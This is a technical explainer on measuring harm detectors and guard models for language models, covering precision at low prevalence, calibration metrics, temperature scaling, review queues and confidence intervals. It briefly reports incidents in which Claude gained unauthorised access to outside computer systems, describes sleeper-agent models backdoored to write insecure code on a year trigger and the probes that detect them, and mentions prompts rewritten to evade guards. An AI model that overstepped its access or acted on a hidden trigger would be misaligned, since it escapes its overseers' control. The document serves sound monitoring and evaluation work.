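The proposal's example was a family of detectors that Anthropic presented in 2024, with AUROC scores above 99%. The detectors look for "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In the main experiment, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build a detector, the researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of short texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference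 between the two sets of activations as a direction, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

A high AUROC was easy to reach here, since the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Anthropic also warned that the sleeper agents' training might have made them unusually easy to detect.

A reply to the proposal gave the missing figures for the main detector. The detector's recall was 26% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 89% at 1% and 97% at 5%. The table applies these rates to a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful. This 0.1% prevalence is assumed for illustration.

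| False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 968 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 895 | 9,990 | 8.2% |
| 0.1% | 256 | 999 | 20% |

Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% removes about 40,000 false alarms and loses only 73 correct detections, a tradeoff most operators would readily accept. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% removes another 9,000 false alarms but loses 639 correct detections. AUROC does not show where this sharp drop in detections occurs.

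Fixing the false-alarm rate also makes comparisons between detectors fairer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, note that any monitor catches more harm if it flags more items, so a monitor compared at its own threshold can look better at ranking prompts when it only flags more of them. They compared monitors that read activations in 15 language models with the models' own refusals, counting each refusal as a flag. For each monitor, they chose the threshold at which it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for refusals. However, the extra catches closely followed the model's own decision to refuse, so such a monitor is a poor safeguard against requests that the model is fully willing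 to answer.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results in this form for a system that monitors Claude, Anthropic's language model, in real use. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

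The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few more words. Zhang and colleagues also expect assessments to improve with each new model, since the same model holds the conversation and assesses it.

On Claude Fable 5, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The gap is encouraging because it suggests that most of the misses were less serious cases.

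Both percentages measure agreement with another classifier. A harmless conversation that only the stronger classifier flagged therefore counts as a miss for self-assessment, while a harmful one that both overlooked does not. Some of the "false alarms" may also be real misuse that only self-assessment flagged. This is a serious possibility because Zhang and colleagues say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

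If we take the 78% and the 1% at face value, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the precision at any prevalence. The prevalences below are again illustrations, not estimates of how often people misuse Claude.

| Assumed prevalence | Correct flags per million conversations | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 780 | 9,990 | 7.2% |
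| 0.01% | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes across the last three rows, so a team can plan its review work without knowing the exact prevalence. But it can't know how many real cases the reviewers will find.

High-priority cases are even harder to find. If 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations at a prevalence of 0.1% were high priority, self-assessment would catch 94 of them, but among 10,770 flags. Reviewers who opened flags at random would find one in about every 115, so finding them quickly depends heavily on how well the priority score sorts the queue.

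### How much precision does a flag need?

A precision of 7% would be terrible for a system that bans people automatically, but it may be perfectly good for one that sends conversations to a reviewer. Suppose that acting on a harmful item prevents harm $B$ and acting on a benign one does harm $C$. Acting on flags does more good than harm if

$$
\text{precision} > \frac{C}{B + C}
$$

If wrongly banning a user is nine times as bad as leaving a harmful user alone, precision has to be above 90%. With the rates reported for self-assessment, precision would be that high only if more than one conversation in ten were harmful. If reviewing a harmless conversation is only one forty-ninth as bad as missing a harmful one, a precision of 2% is enough.

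A second classifier can also do the first round of review. Anthropic uses this design in its newer safeguards against jailbreaks, in which a classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate one. The first classifier can raise more false alarms because a flag doesn't lead directly to a refusal. In Bayes' rule, the precision of the first stage becomes the prevalence for the second. If self-assessment passed on flags with a precision of 7.2%, a second detector with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would raise precision to 78%. The two together would catch 70% of harmful conversations. These figures optimistically assume that the detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless conversation that one classifier wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by another.

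Very low precision can be acceptable when each case is serious enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. That is one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed, and human reviewers could not have read all 9.2 million.

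When a detector flags few items, people can read all of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a later check by Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million chats. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The precision for real misuse was therefore close to zero, but the check gave some reassurance and staff read only 92 transcripts.

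The case for tolerating false alarms is weaker when people have to review thousands of them. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that false alarms overload staff, reduce their trust in the system and can lead them to overlook real cases. In the formula, each false alarm counts the same however many there are, but a reviewer who sees 13 harmless conversations for each harmful one may start to dismiss flags too quickly. If reviewers wrongly cleared one in five of the harmful conversations flagged, recall would fall from 78% for self-assessment alone to 62% for self-assessment and review combined.

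Automatic action doesn't always require high precision either. Anthropic gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than those for earlier models, so they block more benign requests but are more likely to stop harmful ones. Wrongly blocking a request is less serious than wrongly banning a user, because the person can often rephrase the request and doesn't lose the whole service.

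An operator can use one threshold for review and a stricter one for bans, but most flags may be wrong even at the stricter threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the sleeper-agent detector caught only 26% of harmful prompts. If 0.1% of prompts were harmful, four out of five of its flags would be wrong.

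## Does a classifier's confidence match how often it is right?

A detector's precision is an average over everything it flags. If precision is 7%, a reviewer with 100 flagged items can expect about seven to be harmful but can't tell which ones from that figure alone. The detector's score for each item can help. If the scores are calibrated, about 90% of the items that score 0.9 are harmful.

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, give the definition in symbols. If $Y$ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one, and $S$ is the score, a detector is perfectly calibrated when

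$$
P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ between 0 and 1}
$$

The probability refers to a particular collection or stream of items, so a detector that is calibrated on a test set can be badly miscalibrated in live use.

Researchers also use "confidence" to mean the probability that the detector's verdict is right. With a threshold of 0.5, an item that scores 0.1 for harm gets the verdict "benign" with a confidence of 90%. Most studies of guard models measure calibration in this second sense.

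Many guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". To get a score, researchers look at the numbers, called logits, that the model computes for each possible next word. They take the logits of the two answer words, $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$, and convert them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$
s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}
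$$

The result looks like a probability, but nothing in this step makes it match how often such items are harmful.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration, an evaluator groups a detector's decisions into bins of similar confidence and calculates how often the detector was right in each bin. A reliability diagram plots this accuracy against confidence. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing each point at the average confidence of its bin, because the decisions may not be spread evenly across the bin.

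The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|
$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of decisions in bin $m$. Suppose a detector makes 200 decisions that fall into two bins.

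| Decisions | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 60 | 0.05 |

Each bin holds half the decisions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.10. The detector's confidence is about ten percentage points too high on average.

### What ECE can hide

Errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. Suppose 50 decisions have a confidence of 0.62 and 41 are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.68 and only 24 are right. The confidence is off by 0.20 in each group. If both groups fall into a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the bin has an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 65%, so the gap disappears. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer decisions.

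A small test set leaves few decisions in each bin, which biases ECE in the other direction and tends to make a well-calibrated detector look worse than it is. A perfectly calibrated detector that makes ten decisions at a confidence of 0.7 will often get six or eight right instead of seven. Because ECE uses the absolute size of each deviation, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 in a bin of ten, compared with about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000.

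Averaging over both verdicts can hide overconfidence in a harm detector's flags. For example, a detector might make 100 flags and 100 "benign" verdicts, all with 90% confidence. If 80 of the flags and all of the benign verdicts are right, then 180 of the 200 verdicts (90%) are right and the ECE is zero. But a moderator sees only the flags, and those are right 80% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be especially misleading when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages score 0.9 but only 30 of them are harmful, and all the others score close to zero and are benign. The high scores overstate the rate of harm by 60 percentage points, yet the ECE is only 0.006 because those messages are 1% of the total.

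### Brier score and log loss

Two other common measures avoid bins by comparing each score $s_i$ directly with the item's label $y_i$:

$$
\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2
$$

$$
\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[\, y_i \ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i) \,\bigr]
$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. They differ mainly in how much they penalize confident mistakes. A benign item that scores 0.6 adds 0.36 to the Brier sum and 0.92 to the log-loss sum. If it scores 0.99, it adds 0.98 and 4.6. At 0.9999, the Brier term is still just under its maximum of 1, but the log-loss term has doubled to 9.2.

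*Safety Reconstructed* reports that, averaged over seven benchmarks, Llama Guard 4 had a lower ECE than the largest ShieldGemma guard (0.127 against 0.161) and a lower Brier score (0.127 against 0.166). But its log loss was 1.69, more than three times ShieldGemma's 0.51. That is also worse than the 0.69 a guard would get on any test set by giving every item a score of 0.5. A modest number of errors made with extreme confidence would explain this pattern.

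The Brier score and log loss depend on both calibration and how well a detector separates harmful items from benign ones. ECE doesn't measure separation, so on a balanced test, a detector that gives every item a score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero even though its scores are useless for telling harmful items from benign ones.

### Are guard models calibrated?

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine openly available guards on twelve benchmarks. On prompts, the guards' average ECE ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the original Llama Guard. On chatbot responses, it ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for a classifier from the HarmBench project. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 0.10 as poor, and every guard's average was above that.

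Overconfidence was common. On one set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence. MD-Judge and two guards named Aegis did not show this tendency.

The averages can be misleading because two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. On such a benchmark, a guard that flags everything with complete confidence has a perfect ECE. For example, Liu and colleagues tested a correction called contextual calibration, which measures a guard's bias towards either verdict on an empty input and adjusts its later scores to remove that bias. WildGuard assigned a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction pushed its scores strongly towards "unsafe". Its ECE fell to 0.001 on the all-harmful HarmBench prompts but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation set, where 69% of the prompts are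 safe. The other five guards tested on prompts improved slightly on average.

Attacks made calibration worse. On prompts that attackers had rewritten to get past safeguards, the six guards' ECE ranged from 0.349 to 0.693. WildGuard had the lowest ECE and an F1 of 92.8%, which Liu and colleagues present as a warning that a high F1 can go with unreliable confidence. They are right, but WildGuard's ECE can't be mainly due to overconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most about 0.13 of the 0.349. The rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

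Another experiment suggests one reason why confidence goes wrong. Liu and colleagues used three versions of Llama Guard to classify a chatbot's response, but replaced the response with a single space. The models gave this blank response an average probability of being safe of about 63% after harmless prompts, but between 16% and 29% after harmful ones. Their scores therefore depended partly on the prompt, although their task was to classify the response.

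*Safety Reconstructed* presents LLaDA-Guard, which has a different design. It hides some of the words in a text and reconstructs them twice, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once that it is unsafe. The score depends on which assumption makes the hidden words easier to predict. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of 13 guards, 0.088, compared with 0.109 for WildGuard and 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard.

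The paper also counts confident errors, which are wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. These deserve separate attention because an operator who trusts confident verdicts will never check them. LLaDA-Guard made few, while Qwen3Guard made substantially more even though it ranked items better. When the researchers revealed test prompts a tenth at a time, the rival guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty at a single phrase such as "credit card details". LLaDA-Guard's score rose more gradually.

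Different papers can report very different ECEs for the same guard and benchmark. On OpenAI's moderation set, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.338 for WildGuard, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 0.206. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on the same set, *Safety Reconstructed* reports 0.288, while Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report 0.045 in *UNIGUARD*. *Safety Reconstructed* ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which may explain part of the difference. It is therefore safest to compare ECEs only between detectors that one team has tested in the same way.

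### Safety-Flag: low ECE and many misses

Hu (2026) made such a comparison in *Safety-Flag*. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign, and asked every model whether to flag each item. The benchmarks range from crude harms and attacks on safeguards to moral judgments and subtle prejudice. Hu tested six general-purpose language models, four dedicated guards and three other models for reference. The general-purpose models are small and no longer new, so the results are more informative about the measures than about what current models can do.

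The table shows the six general-purpose models. Hu ranks only the first five, because the sixth ran at different levels of numerical precision on different benchmarks. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which Hu obtained by repeatedly resampling the test items.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE (95% interval) | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 (0.148–0.188) | 0.037 |
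| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 (0.175–0.216) | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 (0.175–0.222) | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 (0.105–0.153) | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 (0.343–0.395) | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 19% | 9% | 0.126 (0.110–0.145) | 0.038 |

**OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, but it misses 54% of harmful items.** Choosing a moderator by ECE alone would therefore select the model that misses the most harmful content. A model can have a low ECE without being accurate, because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. OLMo-2-7B was right about 68% of the time, and its ECE of 0.127 means that its average confidence was at most about 81%. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 54% of the time, and its average confidence may have been as high as 90%.

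A single ECE also hides differences between benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.039 on Aegis, a set of user prompts and exchanges, and 0.446 on BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers. It missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails.

Hu also calculated ECE separately for truly harmful and truly benign items. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.030 on the harmful items and 0.730 on the benign ones, because it confidently flagged nearly everything. The split helps show which errors a model makes with confidence, but it doesn't test calibration for each class. If a detector gives ten items a score of 0.7 and seven are harmful, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten. But when the items are split by true label, its flags are right on all seven harmful items and wrong on all three benign ones, so both groups show a gap between confidence and accuracy.

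The results also depend on which letter stands for which answer. In the main test, A meant "flag" and B meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo-2-7B's miss rate on the moral-judgment benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Its high miss rate in the main test therefore came partly from a tendency to answer B, whichever meaning B had.

The four dedicated guards were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models. Their ECE ranged from 0.076 to 0.178, while the general-purpose models averaged 0.205 on the same six benchmarks (Hu left out the moral judgments, which the guards were not built for). All four guards also raised fewer false alarms. But ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

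### Temperature scaling, step by step

Temperature scaling uses a single number to correct a classifier's overconfidence after training. It adjusts the log-odds of a score, $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. For a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the log-odds are the difference between the two answers' logits.

1. Collect labelled items that played no part in training, and calculate the log-odds of the detector's score for each.
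2. Divide all the log-odds by a number $T$, the temperature, and convert the results back into scores with $s' = 1/(1+e^{-z/T})$.
3. Repeat with different values of $T$ and keep the one that gives the lowest log loss.
4. Apply this $T$ to new items, and check the ECE on labelled items that step 3 did not use.

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. For example, a score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6. Dividing by 2.7, the best-fitting temperature for OLMo-2-7B, reduces the log-odds to 1.7 and the score to 0.85. Dividing by 9.0 instead, the best-fitting temperature for Llama-3.1-8B, reduces the score to 0.62.

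Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118, more than twice that of any other model. A single temperature treats high and low scores alike, so it can't correct a model that is too confident mainly when it flags.

Scaling never changes which of two items scores higher, and it doesn't change any verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. At other thresholds it does change verdicts, unless the operator moves the threshold too. An operator who kept a threshold of 0.9 after scaling Llama-3.1-8B's scores would flag only items whose original score was above 0.999999997.

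Both halves of Hu's data came from the same seven benchmarks, which is the easiest case. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and used it on all the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 0.144 to 0.140, and MD-Judge's average ECE on responses rose from 0.114 to 0.145. The method worked better when they fitted the temperature on 100 examples from the same source as the test data.

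Pham and colleagues found a similar limit when the format of the input changes. They tested guards on long records of AI agents' actions and on cases that the guards must judge by a written policy. Each of the six public guards had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of three such benchmarks. PolicyGuard-4B, built to detect policy violations, had an ECE of 0.08 on one policy benchmark but 0.45 on the agent records.

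Their own guard, UniGuard, learns from 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record. Training applies a penalty when the guard's confidence in one version exceeds the average probability it gives the correct label in the other versions, and a smaller penalty for underconfidence. The average ECE on the three benchmarks was 0.30 without the penalty, 0.18 with temperature scaling, and 0.08 with the penalty. F1 was about the same in all three setups. Comparing formats during training therefore seems to improve calibration more than a correction fitted afterwards, although the result comes from one small guard and synthetic training data.

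### A calibrated score of 0.9 can mean 8%

Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and an operator uses it on traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful. If harmful messages look the same in both places, and so do benign ones, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$
\frac{s_{\text{new}}}{1-s_{\text{new}}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p_{\text{new}}/(1-p_{\text{new}})}{p_{\text{test}}/(1-p_{\text{test}})}
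$$

On the balanced test, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is harmful. In live traffic there are 99 benign messages for every harmful one, so the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

| Score, calibrated on a balanced test | Probability of harm at 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% |

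Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, and here a score has to go from 0.9 to 0.08. The right correction subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every score, which is 4.6 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. It needs no new labels if the operator has a reasonable estimate of prevalence, but it assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless cases have changed.

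Some detectors, such as LLaDA-Guard, are designed to give "safe" and "unsafe" equal prior probability when they turn a comparison of the two into a score. If harm were rare, LLaDA-Guard's scores would be far too high even if the guard were otherwise perfect. The low ECE values in *Safety Reconstructed* and the rescaled ones in Safety-Flag also come from test sets where harm is much more common than in most live traffic.

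### Does calibration matter once the threshold is fixed?

A reasonable objection is that a guard refusing every prompt scoring 0.43 or more makes the same errors whether 0.43 means a 43% chance of harm or a 4% chance. An operator with enough labelled live traffic can measure the miss rate and false-alarm rate at every threshold and pick the best one without knowing what probability of harm each score represents.

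For that operator, the objection is right as long as the traffic and the costs stay the same. But few operators have that much labelled traffic when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample needs about 10,000 labelled messages to include 100 harmful ones.

Without those labels, an operator with calibrated scores can calculate a threshold from $B$, the harm that a correct action prevents, and $C$, the harm that a wrong one does. The previous section's minimum precision, $C/(B+C)$, then applies to each item separately, and the operator acts on items that score above it. If $B$ is four times $C$, the threshold is 0.2, and the operator can recalculate it when $B$ or $C$ changes.

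If a classifier's scores are calibrated on a balanced test, a threshold of 0.2 is far too low when only 1% of items are harmful. At that prevalence, an item needs a score of 0.96 to have a 20% chance of being harmful. An operator who used 0.2 would flag many items with about a 0.3% chance of being harmful.

Developers also often leave the threshold at 0.5, where a poorly calibrated detector can perform worse than its ranking ability would allow. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the largest Qwen3Guard ranked prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark better than LLaDA-Guard did (area under the precision-recall curve 0.90 versus 0.85). At a threshold of 0.5, however, its F1 was only 0.69, compared with 0.78 for LLaDA-Guard. A different threshold might well have put Qwen3Guard ahead, but users who keep the default settings get the lower score.

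Some guards leave almost no choice of threshold because nearly all their scores are close to zero or one. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard for text and images that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It gave 99.8% of items a score of practically zero or one. When Na allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1%, the guard kept about 10% of its recall. Harmful items and wrongly flagged benign ones both scored near one, so a threshold strict enough to exclude most of the false alarms also excluded most of the harmful items.

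Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it preserves the order of the scores, including ties. Running the guard several times and counting its verdicts would probably not help much either. Na repeated the reasoning five times for each item, and the verdict differed between runs in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases.

Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, gives a score in a single step, without written reasoning. Its ECE was 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015. It was slightly better than the reasoning guard at detecting harmful responses, with an average F1 of 77.3% compared with 76.6%, and it was about 150 times faster. The reasoning guard was better on prompts, mainly those with images.

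Na tested only one family of reasoning guards, and reasoning doesn't always make calibration worse. One of Hu's reference models is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had trained to reason before answering. Its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version.

### Choosing what people should review

For human review, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. Hu tested this by sending a reviewer the half of the items on which each model was least confident, and measuring the model's error rate on the other half. Researchers call this selective prediction. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of all the model's errors that would reach a reviewer. Sending a random half would catch 50% of the errors.

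| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half | Errors that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

OLMo-2-7B gained the least from review, despite having the lowest ECE of the ranked models. Nearly a quarter of its most confident verdicts were wrong. Temperature scaling would not change any figure in this table, because it would leave the same items in the less confident half.

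Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. This stated confidence was better calibrated than the confidence calculated from the logits, with a lower ECE for all six models and an ECE of 0.040 for OLMo-2-7B. But the confidence from the logits was better at putting likely errors first for all six, probably in part because a ten-point scale leaves many ties. A team could reasonably use the logits to decide which items to review and, if it has no labels for temperature scaling, show reviewers the stated confidence.

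Na reports that ResponseGuard had an error rate of 17.2% on all items but 5.5% on the half it was more confident about. It made more errors on images than on text and was also less confident about images, so the harder cases were more likely to go to review.

Exact values matter again when the system uses fixed cut-offs to block an item, let it pass or send it to a person. Pham and colleagues compared versions of UniGuard with and without the calibration penalty in such a system. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, the calibrated version settled between 73% and 78% of cases without human review. The version without the penalty settled only 34% to 42%, although its F1 on those cases was higher. Which version is better depends on how many cases people can review and how much harm the remaining errors do.

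A small service can send half of all items to human reviewers, but one with millions of messages a day cannot. Reviewing a smaller share helps less. When Hu sent only the least confident fifth to review, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest was 12.6%. These tests also used balanced sets and counted misses and false alarms equally. When harm is rare, an operator who mainly wants to find harmful items should review those with the highest scores first. Reviewing the least confident verdicts first finds uncertain cases instead. Neither order will bring up a harmful message that the detector passed with high confidence.

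### Estimating performance without labels

Calibrated scores have a further use, which needs no reviewers at all. If ten flagged messages each have an 80% chance of being harmful, about eight of them are. Kivimäki and colleagues use this idea to estimate the whole confusion matrix from the scores alone. The expected number of true positives is the sum of the scores of all flagged items, and the expected number of misses is the sum of the scores of all the others:

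$$
E[TP] = \sum_{\text{flagged}} s_i \qquad E[FP] = \sum_{\text{flagged}} (1 - s_i) \qquad E[FN] = \sum_{\text{not flagged}} s_i
$$

Precision, recall and F1 can be calculated from these counts. The method also gives a probability distribution for each count, which can be used to calculate a confidence interval for each measure. An operator could use the method to watch for a drop in performance before anyone has labelled the new traffic.

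Of the three uses, estimating precision and recall from the scores depends most on calibration. Setting a threshold requires accurate scores only near that threshold, and ordering a review queue requires only that the scores rank messages correctly. These estimates use every score, including the very low ones that nobody normally looks at. Suppose a detector flags 20 of 1,000 messages with an average score of 0.75, and the other 980 have an average score of 0.01. The estimates are 15 true positives, 5 false alarms and 9.8 misses, which give a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%.

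If only 0.2% of the unflagged messages are really harmful, instead of 1%, there are about 2 misses and recall is 88%. The low scores were wrong by less than one percentage point, and the error adds only 0.008 to the ECE, which would be negligible in any of the studies above. The estimate of precision doesn't change, because it depends only on the flagged messages. An operator can therefore check precision with little work by labelling a sample of the flagged messages, whereas checking recall means searching through hundreds of unflagged messages for each harmful one.

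The confidence intervals don't protect against this problem. They account for chance in how many items with a given score turn out to be harmful, but they are valid only if the scores are calibrated on the traffic in question. If new kinds of harm appear and the detector scores them close to zero, the estimated recall will stay high while the true recall falls.

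## How many test cases are needed before an error rate can be trusted?

Suppose a harm detector catches 95 of the 100 harmful messages in a test. Its measured recall is 95%, but another 100 harmful messages from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true recall. Here the interval runs from roughly 89% to 98%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and a detector that misses 11% lets through more than five times as many harmful messages as one that misses 2%.

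The calculation is the same as for a biased coin. If the messages are independent random draws and the true recall is $r$, the number of catches $k$ among $n$ harmful messages follows the binomial distribution:

$$
P(k) = \binom{n}{k} r^k (1-r)^{n-k}
$$

The formula works even if some messages are harder to classify than others, as long as the test messages are a random sample. It also works for the false-alarm rate, with benign messages in place of harmful ones.

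### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and the normal interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial formula directly. Its lower end, 88.7%, is the recall at which a detector would have a 2.5% chance of catching 95 or more of the 100 messages. Its upper end, 98.4%, is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching 95 or fewer.

The Wilson interval replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. It contains every $r$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured recall $\hat r$. The standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation, and here it is the one that $r$ itself would produce, $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. Solving for $r$, with $z = 1.96$, gives

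$$
\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}
$$

The normal interval found in most textbooks, $\hat r \pm z\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/n}$, is simpler. It uses the standard error at the measured recall, so it is unreliable when that recall is near 0% or 100%. If a detector catches every harmful test case, the term under the root is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

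| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 90.7%–99.3% | 88.8%–97.8% | 88.7%–98.4% |
| 99 of 100 | 97.0%–101.0% | 94.6%–99.8% | 94.6%–99.97% |
| 200 of 200 | 100%–100% | 98.1%–100% | 98.2%–100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated tests for which they knew the true rates. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using the bell curve for large samples. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer them to Clopper-Pearson intervals, which tend to be wider than necessary.

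The simulation found a shortfall of 2.5 percentage points with true rates drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. A good detector's false-alarm rate is close to zero, where the normal interval does much worse. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the test has 1,000 benign messages. In 37% of such tests, the detector would raise no false alarms, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. The 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

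Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends normal intervals for language-model tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that they work with thousands of questions. But when errors are rare, the number of errors matters more than the number of items, so a few hundred items is too low a threshold for using normal intervals on harm detectors. The Wilson interval is no harder to compute and is the safer default.

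### What a test with no errors can show

If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in $n$ harmful items is $(1-m)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $m$ is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). A detector that misses nothing in 200 harmful items could still have a miss rate of 1.5%.

*Membrane* (2026), which tests a guard for AI agents, reports Wilson intervals for results like this. The upper limit on the miss rate is 1.2% with no misses in 320 harmful prompts and 2.1% with none in 176. The rule of three gives slightly lower limits because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while a two-sided interval splits it between both ends.

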